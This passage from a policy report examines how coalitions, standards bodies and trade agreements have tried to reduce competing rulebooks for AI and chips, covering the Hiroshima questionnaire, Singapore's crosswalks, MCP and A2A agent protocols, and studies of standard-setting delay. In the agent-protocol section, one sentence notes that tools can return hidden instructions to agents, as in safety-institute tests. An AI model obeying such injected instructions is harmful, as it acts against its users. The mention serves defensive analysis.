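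These changes helped to attract more organisations. The OECD listed 55 that had pledged to report, more than twice the number of earlier reports. The list includes Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school. More than a dozen of the organisations are French, probably because France was hosting the G7. Anthropic, Google and the Japanese telecoms company NTT pledged to take part in the first round but are not on the new list. They may have reported later, since the OECD accepts reports all year and set 1 September as the date for inclusion in its next analysis.

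The total could also grow even as the developers for whom the G7 wrote the code contribute less. If 80 organisations report next year and 60 of them only use other companies' models, the OECD would learn more about how AI spreads through the economy, but perhaps less about the most capable systems. Separate totals for the three roles would show this.

Less than three weeks after the launch, G7 leaders met in Évian, France, and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues point out that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process. The declaration on protecting children online still favoured a harmonised, interoperable framework among advanced economies over isolated national regulations. There is no public explanation for the omission. The leaders may have considered the questionnaire a matter for officials, or some may not have wanted to endorse it.

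The OECD can run the questionnaire even if G7 leaders don't mention it. Japan has also built support outside the G7 through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which it launched in 2024 with several dozen countries. The group adopted an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026 and has admitted civil society organisations as partners. But only governments could decide to give the reports legal weight, and the Évian summit was an obvious occasion for the G7 to do so.

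### Could a report replace a legal filing?

No regulator is known to accept a Hiroshima report in place of the filing it requires. According to CADE, the OECD stresses that listing a company does not endorse or certify it.

The OECD invites organisations to update their reports once a year. California's law requires reports of critical safety incidents within days or even hours, so a yearly questionnaire can't replace them.

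A developer's answers to the OECD partly overlap with the risk frameworks that California and New York require, so a regulator could accept them in place of some of the descriptive material and ask only for what was missing. The regulator would need some assurance that the answers were true, because a company that exaggerates in a voluntary report doesn't face the same penalties as one that misleads an authority. The simplest solution would be for the company to submit the same text to the regulator and take legal responsibility for it.

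Japan would have little to waive if it went first, because its 2025 AI law relies on guidance and cooperation and does not require a comparable report.

For voluntary disclosure, the questionnaire reaches step 4 on the convergence scale (a common specification), because companies can use one format to describe their practices to the public in every G7 country. For legal filings it reaches only step 2 (a shared vocabulary), and a company that takes part has one more form to fill in.

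### One requirement through a crosswalk

Singapore began with AI Verify, an open-source testing toolkit, rather than a questionnaire. The toolkit combines technical tests with a checklist of processes that a company should have in place. In 2023 Singapore and NIST published a crosswalk that maps AI Verify to NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Another crosswalk maps AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001.

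A bank's loan decisions can illustrate what a company gains from such a mapping. Suppose the bank uses a model to make these decisions and wants to know whether it treats men and women fairly. Of the 500 men and 500 women in its records who would have repaid, the model rejected 50 men (10%) and 90 women (18%). The bank can use AI Verify to measure this gap of 8 percentage points, and the checklist prompts it to record why it chose this measure of fairness.

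The table compares the wording of the three documents on this one subject.

| What the bank needs | AI Verify | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurement of bias | Software calculates error rates for each group | Calls for an evaluation of fairness and bias but supplies no software | No specific measurement, but the result can support the required impact assessment |
| A written record | Part of the checklist | Calls for documented results | Requires documented assessments |
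| Oversight of the whole organisation | Some process checks | Covered in the part on governance | Requires internal audits and reviews by senior management |
| A maximum acceptable gap | None | None | None |

The bank can therefore use one test report as evidence under all three documents. It would still need audits and management reviews to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It also wouldn't know whether a gap of 8 points was acceptable, because none of the documents sets a limit. Whether the gap is acceptable depends on discrimination law, which differs between countries.

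A crosswalk can also match requirements that differ in detail. A regulator might judge fairness by the share of all men and women who get loans, including those who would not have repaid. The bank would then need a different calculation from the same records, even though the crosswalk would correctly show that both authorities require a test for bias. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* defines regulatory interoperability as the consistency and overlap of rules across jurisdictions and sectors. By that definition, a crosswalk doesn't increase interoperability, but it helps companies find where rules already overlap.

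Crosswalks also go out of date. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from its framework. AI Verify has a principle on society and the environment, so such a revision could leave some of its items without a counterpart in the NIST framework. Singapore would then have to update the crosswalk, and companies that had relied on the old version would have to recheck their evidence.

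Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, offers a more ambitious account of what Singapore is doing. Even the developers of a large AI model can't fully explain its answers, so governments turn to audits, certificates and disclosure. Tran argues that this moves authority from people who understand the technology to those who control the checking, and that a country both superpowers find credible can therefore broker between their rulebooks. Tran applies the theory to Singapore, South Korea and India, and describes three strategies: delaying commitment, aligning selectively, and translating between rival sets of norms.

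The crosswalks fit the last of these, but the theory probably overstates the authority they bring. Singapore doesn't decide whether an American or European regulator accepts a result from AI Verify. The documents it connected are also voluntary, so neither crosswalk relieves a company of a legal duty. Both are at step 3 on the convergence scale, and they are more useful to a company whose customers ask for different frameworks than to one that faces different laws.

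### AI in digital trade agreements

Singapore has also included AI in trade agreements, which have more legal force than a crosswalk. It signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement with Chile and New Zealand in 2020, and South Korea joined in 2024. In the agreement's article on AI, the parties acknowledge the benefits of eventually aligning their frameworks internationally. They "shall endeavour" to promote frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible AI, and to take account of recognised principles such as transparency and fairness.

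The agreement is binding, but this clause obliges the parties only to try. A government that adopted an unusual AI law could say it had considered the recognised principles and reached its own conclusion, and another party would find it very hard to prove a breach. The clause also doesn't require anyone to accept a foreign test, so the agreement is at step 2 on AI.

The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement would cover a larger group. Southeast Asian governments began negotiating it in 2023 and intend it to be binding. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), published in August, still called the agreement "proposed". It cites the agreement and the EU AI Act as examples of standards others could adopt. That comparison is generous, because the AI Act sets duties for companies that sell AI systems, while the ASEAN agreement is mainly about digital trade and cross-border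 data flows. The 2023 negotiating framework put AI under cooperation on emerging topics, which suggests that members would commit more to discussing AI than to common requirements.

ASEAN has political reasons to keep its AI clause loose. Its members work with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time so that no single power dominates, a practice that the Bennett School's *Plural Pragmatism* (2026) calls multi-alignment. A detailed AI chapter might force them to choose one side's approach. The loose clause avoids that, but it does little for a company that has to satisfy several ASEAN regulators.

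### Counting agreements among middle powers

These agreements are part of a wider increase in cooperation that leaves out both the United States and China. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, uses the term "workarounding" for middle powers cooperating in this way to gain more room for manoeuvre. Its paper *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* draws on a database of such cooperation.

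The researchers tracked 24 middle powers with substantial technological capacity, including Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, along with 32 partner countries. They used targeted internet searches to collect agreements from 1990 to July 2025 that involved at least two of the 24. They excluded agreements that included the United States or China, and those between the EU and only one of the 24. For each agreement, they recorded its members, its type, how formal it was, and the sectors and technologies it covered.

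The search found 186 agreements between 2020 and July 2025. About 95 (51%) covered more than one sector, and about 78 (42%) covered three or more. The increase began before Donald Trump returned to office, so his policies can't be the only cause. Part of the increase may come from the method, since a search in 2025 is more likely to find a recent agreement than one from the 1990s.

The institute counts a joint research programme and a deal on technical rules as one entry each, and it gives no figure for agreements on standards. The total is good evidence that middle powers are cooperating more, but it doesn't show that companies have fewer rulebooks to follow.

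The criteria also exclude some of the agreements most likely to connect rival camps. In March 2026, Australia, Japan and Singapore led an interim agreement on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization's meeting in Yaoundé. Seventeen of the 24 middle powers signed, and so did China. The Quincy Institute presents the agreement as an example of middle powers' influence on trade rules, but the database would have to exclude it because China signed. An agreement between China and 17 middle powers probably reduces fragmentation more than one between two middle powers.

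Even agreements that deal directly with AI rules can multiply without reducing the number of rulebooks. If every pair of the 24 countries signed its own agreement, there would be 276 agreements (24 × 23 / 2) and still 24 national rulebooks. Mapping each country's rulebook to a common reference such as ISO/IEC 42001 would be simpler, because it would require only 24 mappings.

Comparing rulebooks through a common reference loses some detail. Suppose the reference has 100 requirements, and two countries' rulebooks each match 80 of them. The two rulebooks could share anywhere from 60 to 80 of those requirements. They may also share requirements that the reference doesn't contain. For instance, two laws could both require a strategy for legal compliance, but a company that compared them through ISO/IEC 42001 would miss the match because that standard leaves legal compliance out.

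### "Minimum viable interoperability" by 2027

At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, Costa Rica suggested a more limited goal, "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House supports the idea and breaks it down into five elements, which it considers technical enough for countries to agree on even while political tensions rise.

| Element | What countries could build on | Main obstacle |
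|---|---|---|
| Shared terminology | ISO/IEC 22989 and the OECD's definition of AI | Laws have their own definitions |
| Comparable risk classes | The EU's "high-risk" and South Korea's "high-impact" systems | A comparison doesn't change what each law covers |
| Consistent documentation | The Hiroshima questionnaire | No known regulator accepts it |
| Interoperable incident reports | Existing duties in California, New York and the EU | Deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days |
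| Multilingual evaluation | Joint tests led by Singapore, Japan and the UK | AI markers are less reliable in some languages |

Governments could finish a glossary and a table of risk classes by the end of 2027, because neither requires a new law. A common incident form is also realistic, and would let a company send the same description of an incident to every authority, even if their deadlines differed. Common deadlines would take longer, since legislatures would have to amend laws they have only just passed.

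The UN forum may not last long enough to supervise the work. Its second session is due in New York in May 2027, and participants in the meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that it has no mandate to meet after that. Priorities also differed in the consultations before Geneva, where governments ranked building their own capacity first and most other groups ranked safety first. A government without staff to test AI systems may care more about training than about whether two foreign incident-reporting forms match.

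Chatham House has proposed the UK as an organiser. In August it cited the country's AI safety research, its membership of Pax Silica, its contacts with Washington and Beijing, and its links to poorer countries through the Commonwealth. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), which it published in October, argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that the UK should help. By December Chatham House was looking beyond middle powers. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the UK can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China on board.

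The British government has taken up part of this. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use the G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

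These guardrails overlap with the Hiroshima code, which already covers incidents and openness about risks. A separate British text on the same subjects would give developers another document to read. The UK could avoid this by using the OECD's questionnaire for the guardrail on openness and focusing on independent checks, which the questionnaire doesn't provide. The G20 would also bring in China, India and Brazil, which did not help write the G7's code and may not want to adopt it unchanged.

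US opposition is a more immediate difficulty. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, that a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. A compact without a new body might avoid that objection, but someone would still have to do the checking.

### How much leverage do they need?

Many analysts doubt that middle powers can achieve much. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) says the political economy of AI makes coordination "close to impossible". The United States and China put national advantage first, and middle powers are struggling to close a growing gap in AI capacity. The report recommends preparing for an AI crisis that might make governments more willing to act. Brookings observes that middle powers fall back on Washington-led frameworks when they have not built a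 complementary one. The Carnegie Endowment says middle powers' interests and values differ too much for a consistent united front, and expects shifting groups of countries to join particular projects.

Others see more bargaining power. In another analysis, Chatham House argues that countries can exercise power by shaping standards and governing access as well as by leading in technology. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) points to the supply chain as a source of this power. ASML's lithography machines are the familiar example, but Liu also reports that Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon for China, the largest producer of the raw material. Small coalitions could combine such strengths while letting each member keep its own rules, as long as those rules led to equivalent results.

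Liu's own history of the chip trade shows the risk of using this power. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. A middle power that threatened to withhold machines or materials over AI standards might win a concession once and then lose the customer.

The two sides are partly arguing about different goals. Middle powers would need a great deal of leverage to make the United States or China change its rules, but much less to accept one another's paperwork. If Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and the UK each required a yearly risk report, a developer that sold in all five would write five reports. Under mutual recognition it would write one, whatever the United States and China did. The developer would still have to file separately in California and the EU, so its total would fall from seven reports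 to three.

Most of these countries don't yet have a general AI law that requires such a report, which helps to explain why there has been so little to recognise. It also means they could still agree on a common report before they write it into law, as chipmakers agreed on carriers for 300 mm wafers before they ordered the machines. Agreement will become harder with each country that adopts its own form, because its officials will have built their procedures around it.

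## Protocols for AI agents

Software companies have agreed on common formats for AI agents much faster than governments have agreed on common reports. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and its main competitors adopted it within about a year. MCP connects an agent to tools, such as a database or a calendar. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts both protocols. Eight American companies have guaranteed seats on its board.

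### One task from start to finish

An AI purchasing agent that orders a pump for a factory and arranges delivery with a freight company may need to call tools and pass work to other agents. The Model Context Protocol project's release notes (2026) give sample messages for calling a tool and describe changes to tool lists and authorization. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains how one agent passes work to another.

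- The agent finds a tool. The supplier runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents. When the agent asks for a list, the server returns the name of each tool and the inputs it needs, such as a part number and a quantity.
- The agent proves that it may place orders. MCP relies on OAuth, a web standard that lets one service act for a user on another without the user's password. An employee approves the connection in a browser, and the agent receives a token to attach to its requests.
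- The agent sends the order. Its message gives the protocol version, the operation, the tool's name and the inputs. If the price has risen, the server can reply with a question. The agent's software gets the employee's answer and repeats the order with the answer attached.
- The agent passes on the delivery. The freight company's agent has published an agent card, which describes what it can do and how to reach it. The purchasing agent reads the card and delegates the job through A2A.

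A2A's first stable version, released in March 2026, lets the freight company sign its card cryptographically. The purchasing agent can then check who issued the card, though a signature doesn't prove that the freight agent does good work.

MCP covers the first three steps and A2A the last, so a company may need both. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) calls them complementary, and counting them as rivals would overstate the fragmentation. But the boundary between them is becoming less clear. The November roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) lists new kinds of messaging first among its priorities, to support jobs that run for minutes, servers that send updates unprompted, and users who redirect a job midway. A tool that can do all this is hard to tell apart from an agent, so the two protocols could start to compete for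 the same work.

### From company projects to a foundation

The companies that wrote these protocols gave them to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source software.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP |
| March 2025 | IBM launches the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and donates it to the Linux Foundation |
| April 2025 | Google launches A2A |
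| June 2025 | Google donates A2A to the Linux Foundation |
| August 2025 | ACP merges into A2A |
| December 2025 | The Linux Foundation forms the Agentic AI Foundation, which takes over MCP |
| August 2026 | A2A joins the Agentic AI Foundation |

The new foundation's first projects were MCP, from Anthropic; goose, a program from Block that runs agents; and AGENTS.md, a format from OpenAI for giving instructions to coding agents. The founding announcement by the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that already used MCP. The foundation therefore can't have caused that convergence on MCP, although it may help preserve it.

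Membership rights depend heavily on what a member pays. The table uses the Agentic AI Foundation's prices for existing Linux Foundation members.

| Class | Dues | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | The right to nominate candidates for a shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | A place in working groups and nominations to committees |
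| Associate (non-profits, universities and government bodies) | None | Participation without a vote or a board seat |

The Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At the listed price, they contribute $2.8 million in total. The foundation's announcements imply about 40 Gold members by May 2026, who would contribute $8 million if all stayed and paid full price. The Gold members would provide nearly three times as much money as the Platinum members for a much smaller share of the board.

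The Agentic AI Foundation had 190 member organisations in 2026, and its new members included government agencies, national laboratories and universities (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026). This makes it a multi-stakeholder coalition, though companies control it.

Platinum members also have one representative each on the Technical Committee, which the foundation's board appointed to set entry requirements and review new projects. A rival protocol would therefore have to pass review by companies that already use MCP or A2A. A group of Core Maintainers, rather than the committee, decides which changes to MCP to accept. The group includes the Anthropic engineer who co-invented the protocol and an engineer from OpenAI. Anyone can propose a change, but it needs a sponsor before formal review. An earlier MCP roadmap called the maintainers' review of every proposal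 a bottleneck.

### Why IBM gave up its protocol

IBM's ACP did much the same job as A2A. Blair and Segal (2025), in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, announced the merger on behalf of IBM and Google. IBM's team stopped active development, moved its technology to A2A and published instructions for users to switch. BeeAI, the platform for which IBM had created ACP, switched too, and an adapter made existing agents work with A2A. Kate Blair, who had overseen ACP, joined A2A's steering committee alongside representatives of Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow and SAP.

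Market share could explain most of this. A2A had more than 50 supporting organisations at launch and more than 100 by the time Google donated it. ACP was only five months old when it merged, so few companies can have built much on it. In the ten-country example, a country that only slightly prefers its own standard switches even without a coalition, and IBM may have had a similarly slight preference for ACP.

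The coalition probably made the switch easier in two ways. Google had already given A2A to the Linux Foundation, so IBM could contribute its work to a neutral host instead of a competitor's project. The committee seat also partly compensated IBM by giving it influence over the protocol that replaced its own. The merger came two months after Google's donation, which fits this explanation, but Blair and Segal say the teams had seen how similar their approaches were as soon as A2A appeared.

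Cisco had a similar project, AGNTCY, which it also gave to the Linux Foundation. A Cisco engineer later said that the community "came together around a shared vision" after Google contributed A2A. Payments may be harder to unify, because more than 60 organisations support the Agent Payments Protocol, which extends A2A, while OpenAI has its own Agentic Commerce Protocol, also called ACP.

### Adoption figures and version conflicts

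The largest adoption figures are for downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries that developers use to build clients and servers. On the day of the July 2026 release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million downloads a month, four times the number at the start of the year. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project put the figure at close to half a billion. By November, total downloads since launch had passed 5 billion, according to the project's anniversary post in Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026).

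These numbers overstate the number of users, because automated systems download the same library again each time they rebuild a program. Contributor counts are also uncertain. The anniversary post mentions more than 2,500, while a Linux Foundation dashboard shows 11,145, presumably because the dashboard counts more kinds of activity. A better sign of real use is a report from Honeycomb, a software monitoring company, that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

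Developers had also published more than 10,000 MCP servers by December 2025. The July release created a problem for them because it changed how clients and servers start communicating. Under the older versions, a client and server first exchanged opening messages to start a session, and the client then had to keep using the same copy of the server. In the new version, each request carries everything the server needs, so any copy can handle it. This makes large services cheaper and easier to run, but old and new software can't communicate unless one side supports both versions. The table follows the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026).

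| | Old server | New server | Server that supports both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old client | Works | Fails | Works |
| New client | Fails | Works | Works |
| Client that supports both | Works | Works | Works |

If 20% of clients support only the old form, 20% only the new one and 60% both, and servers divide the same way, then 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8% of random client-server pairs can't connect. If every server supported both forms, every pair could connect even if no client changed. Dual support is much less of a burden here than in chiplets, where it takes up space on the die. The official Ruby SDK, for example, lets a server handle both old and new clients.

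Some failures are harder to notice. An old server may not respond to a new request, or may carry it out under the old rules. Implementations of the same version can also differ. According to the November roadmap, developers disagree about how a tool should return its results because the specification allows two forms at once.

Until this release, MCP had no formal policy on removing features. The maintainers now promise at least 12 months' notice in most cases, and a proposed change to the specification can't become final until the project has a matching conformance test. They have also moved to a release every six months. The next is due on 30 March 2027, instead of December 2026 as first planned.

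### NIST, ISO, the ITU and China

Government work on agents has concentrated on security and identity. In February 2026 CAISI launched a programme to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and security research. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the danger of a "fragmented ecosystem" as one reason for the programme, which is also meant to cement American dominance in AI. NIST asked for comments on agent security by March and on agent identity by April.

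It then began a series of articles on identity. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out principles for managing agents' identities in late October. Companies don't have to follow this advice. Doug Cossa, an American intelligence official, said in August that the US government also had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

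ISO and IEC's standards mostly apply at a different level from agent protocols. Their vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines the term "AI agent", and a company can include its agents in its ISO/IEC 42001 management system, but neither standard specifies the messages that agents exchange. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, put agent security on the programme of its July 2026 summit, where a workshop on testing built on the ITU's benchmarking work, as Tanner and colleagues report. MCP's maintainers have closer ties to the Internet Engineering Task Force and plan to coordinate their work on identity with two of its working groups.

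Large companies in China are using A2A, the protocol that Google started. Huawei has adopted it for communication between Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, and agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers through A2A, so that users can ask an assistant to send a message or start a video call. The Agentic AI Foundation, which reports these cases, has an interest in presenting them well, but using a protocol in phone software takes more work than signing a list of supporters.

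Huawei's choice doesn't commit Chinese standards bodies to A2A. Chinese membership of UCIe didn't stop them from writing their own chiplet interface. A separate agent protocol would be easier to bridge than a separate chip interface, since a software adapter could translate most messages. Identity would be harder to bridge, because the two sides would have to trust each other's credentials as well as read them.

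### Fixing the rules early

A common protocol saves developers a great deal of work. If 20 kinds of agent each need a custom connection to 50 tools, developers have to build 1,000 connections. With one protocol they build 20 clients and 50 servers, or 70 pieces of software. A small company can write one server and reach the users of several competing assistants. The savings are greatest if the protocol arrives before developers have built custom connections.

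Weak security choices spread just as quickly. MCP's authorization is designed for a person who is present to give consent in a browser, but agents increasingly work while the user is away, or create further agents that should have fewer permissions than their parent. According to the November roadmap, existing servers rely on long-lived tokens and on API keys that users paste in. Anyone who steals such a key can use it. The maintainers want to tie tokens to the client that requested them and to let agents sign in with their own identity, but the working group for this is still forming, two years after MCP's release.

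Even a known flaw takes time to remove. The July version made clients check which authorization server had sent a reply, to prevent an attacker from tricking them into mistaking one server for another. For now, servers only "should" include the information needed for this check, but the project expects a future version to make clients reject replies without it. Requiring it immediately would have cut off servers that hadn't been updated.

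Better identity checks would also not stop some attacks. A tool with valid credentials can still return text containing hidden instructions, like those the AI safety institutes used to test agents.

There is less evidence that the protocols favour their founders. The eight Platinum companies have an advantage in the foundation that no newcomer can buy, but they compete with one another, and anyone can use the specifications without joining, as with UCIe. The July release suggests that the early start was worth the risk, because the maintainers were still able to replace a central part of MCP. Such changes will become harder as more companies depend on it.

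A2A and ACP reached step 6 on the convergence scale because one specification replaced the other. MCP is at step 4, a common specification with a shared test suite, although some of its users are currently split between its old and new versions. It has not reached step 5 because no known regulator accepts a conformance result in place of its own security checks. Agent identity is further behind, at about step 2. Many developers share OAuth's vocabulary, but an agent may still need a pasted key for one supplier and an employee with a browser for the next.

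## Did the coalitions reduce the number of competing rulebooks?

Agent protocols are the only case of the eight where one rulebook completely replaced a rival. The table compares the results, and its last column gives the strongest reason to doubt that the coalition caused them.

| Case | Rival rulebooks before | Rival rulebooks after | Highest step | Strongest alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
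| 300 mm wafers | Ten carrier systems at the previous wafer size | Two carrier types | 4 | Automation required a common carrier |
| Chiplet interfaces | Companies' private links | UCIe, GB/T 46280 and ACC | 4 among UCIe users, 2 between UCIe and GB/T 46280 | Publishing the design might have been enough |
| Chip forums between governments | Six sets of rules on tariffs, subsidies and encryption | Still six, with some shared tariff cuts | 4, for measuring water reuse | Other industries also lobbied for the tariff cuts |
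| Pax Silica and WAICO | National export controls | The same controls, with no common list | 2, among ten members | The US–China split came first |
| AI safety institutes | Each institute's own test settings | A common guide that leaves testers some choices | 4, in part | The guide largely follows an American draft |
| ISO and European AI standards | No management standard for AI | ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 | 3, for management systems | Europeans had edited many of the ISO texts |
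| Hiroshima questionnaire and Singapore's crosswalks | Separate national and voluntary frameworks | The same frameworks plus a questionnaire | 4, for voluntary disclosure | Participants probably had these practices already |
| Agent protocols | A2A and ACP between agents, MCP for tools | A2A between agents, MCP for tools | 6, for A2A and ACP | A2A already had many more supporters |

The number of competing rulebooks clearly fell for wafer carriers and for protocols between agents. It rose for AI management standards, from none to two. In most other cases the rulebooks stayed in place, and at best the coalition made it easier to comply with several of them. None of the coalitions persuaded governments to accept one another's tests or certificates (step 5). The merger of A2A and ACP didn't need that step because no government had to approve it.

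### Interfaces, tests and laws

Common interfaces spread most easily because a company that adopts one can immediately connect to more customers and suppliers. Test methods don't have this advantage. Two institutes that use different settings can each still get a score, and matching their settings helps only when a regulator or customer accepts the result. Laws are even harder to align because a legislature that copies a foreign rule takes the political risk itself, while much of the saving goes to companies abroad.

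Chiplets don't fit this pattern well. The UCIe interface has wide support, but China still wrote its own. China's home market is probably large enough to support a separate network of suppliers, and an adaptor between two chiplet designs takes up silicon.

The pattern could also come from who took part. Companies wrote the interfaces, while governments handled most of the tests and laws, so eight cases aren't enough to separate the effect of the subject from that of the membership. The formula for water reuse is weak evidence that membership matters, because rival chip companies agreed on this measurement even though it doesn't help anyone's products connect.

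Open membership had mixed results. The 300 mm groups included nearly all the large chipmakers and agreed on common wafer carriers. UCIe and SC 42 both admitted Chinese members, but a separate Chinese standard still appeared alongside UCIe, and a European one alongside SC 42. The AI institute network, which excludes China, made more progress on testing than the World Semiconductor Council, which includes China, made on encryption.

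Openness seems to have helped mainly by making the competing rulebooks more alike. Chinese engineers could base their tests on UCIe, and Europe could reuse ISO's vocabulary. An exclusive coalition may agree sooner because it starts with fewer disagreements, but the countries it leaves out are often those whose rules differ most.

### Delay in internet standards

Larger studies give a better idea of what slows agreement. Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2010) examined 2,601 draft documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was becoming commercial. Simcoe measured companies' presence by the share of email domains on each committee's mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

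A committee full of companies might also be slow because its technology is complicated. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with the Task Force's informational and experimental documents. These go through the same review but carry no endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them.

Each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Company participation grew by about 30 points, which implies a delay of 234 days, or nearly eight months. The average standard took 774 days. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same committee, the effect fell to 5.4 days per point, so its direction is more certain than its size. The effect was largest for applications and transport protocols, where companies were developing new products.

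Simcoe's model helps explain when such delay is wasteful. In each round, committee members may improve their designs, which can make waiting worthwhile. The member with the best design, the winner, then offers the losers concessions in return for their agreement. If a concession that costs the winner €1 is worth €1 to a loser, the committee stops at the right time. But if it is worth only 50 cents, a loser who expects to gain €10 million by holding out needs concessions that cost the winner €20 million, and the winner may prefer to keep arguing.

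Standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer than other documents, though the difference was not statistically significant when comparing documents within the same committee. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to trade.

These findings probably apply to agent protocols, which resemble internet standards and have the same kind of commercial participants. Delays are likely in payments because companies already support rival protocols. Conflict over chip interfaces could be worse, because redesigning a chip costs more than revising software, but Simcoe didn't measure that. The figures are weak evidence about AI laws, which legislatures can pass by majority vote. They also come from one organisation with few competitors and measure time, so they don't show whether slow committees lead to more rival standards.

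A coalition could also shorten disputes over standards by letting a neutral party break deadlocks. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe find that this may work better than either a long wait or a random choice, even if the neutral party doesn't know which proposal is best.

### Consortia and patents

Companies often form a smaller consortium to settle their differences before the formal committee chooses a design. *Joint innovation in ICT standards* (Baron, Ménière and Pohlmann, 2012) examined whether companies filed more patents in a standard's technical field after joining a consortium. The study covered 578 information and communications standards, 242 companies and 21 consortia.

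Joining a coalition could lead a company to do less research or more. A member has a better idea of what the committee will choose, so it can drop useless research or invest more in research that is likely to succeed. Baron and colleagues expected the result to depend on whether companies were already racing for patents. As a sign of such a race, they used the share of participants that only do research. These firms sell no products based on the standard, so they have reason to take part only if royalties alone are profitable.

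In the estimate with the most controls, based on 158 company-standard pairs, joining a consortium raised patent filings by about 21% where there were no research-only firms (e^0.194 ≈ 1.21). Where such firms made up 20% of participants, joining lowered filings by about 7% (e^(0.194 − 1.349 × 0.2) ≈ 0.93). Baron and colleagues report a positive effect in about 92% of observations, but this figure is rough because they say the effect turns negative when research-only firms exceed 6% of participants, while their coefficients imply a threshold of about 14%.

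Two rival consortia could both encourage research, so more patents do not mean fewer standards. Delcamp and Leiponen (2012) offer more direct evidence of coordination from a study of 32 wireless consortia from 2000 to 2005. They found that fellow members were more likely to cite one another's patents in later inventions essential to UMTS, a mobile phone standard, which suggests that members were building on the same technology.

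A simple comparison could also make consortia look ineffective just because they take on the hardest disputes. *Who Cooperates in Standards Consortia* (2013) links consortia to strong technological rivalry and finds that companies tend to join the same consortium as others whose research could substitute for their own.

The patent results are relevant to chiplets, where companies could design competing circuits for the same link. They are much less relevant to AI evaluation guides and crosswalks, which give companies little to patent.

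### Harmonised standards and trade

If common standards save companies money, they should also increase trade. Schmidt and Steingress (2022) tested this in *No double standards*, using data on 26 countries from 1995 to 2014. They recorded a harmonisation event whenever an importing country's standards body issued a voluntary standard that the exporting country had also issued. They compared trade in the affected products with trade in others, controlling for changes in each country's supply and demand.

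Each harmonisation event increased trade in the product by 0.59% on average, about as much as a tariff cut of 0.15 percentage points. Exports took around two years to respond. When Schmidt and Steingress also controlled for tariffs, the estimate fell to 0.36%, with weaker statistical support. But harmonisation was so common that it accounted for between 5% and 13% of the growth in trade, at least five times as much as tariff cuts.

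The gains went to large companies. Among French exporters, only the largest quarter increased their sales, by 1.1%, and the number of exporters did not change significantly. Schmidt and Steingress attribute this to the fixed cost of adopting a standard. Suppose redesigning a product for a standard costs €10 million and would earn a large company €6 million in each of two countries and a small company €2 million in each. If the countries have different standards, neither company redesigns its product, because each redesign would cost more than it earned. If the countries share a standard, a single redesign would earn the large company €12 million but the small one only €4 million.

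This counts against the argument that common rules mainly help small firms. They may help small firms only when compliance costs little, as with a free software protocol, or when the law requires it anyway. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is closer to the French case, because the company must pay for audits and new procedures before it gains any customers.

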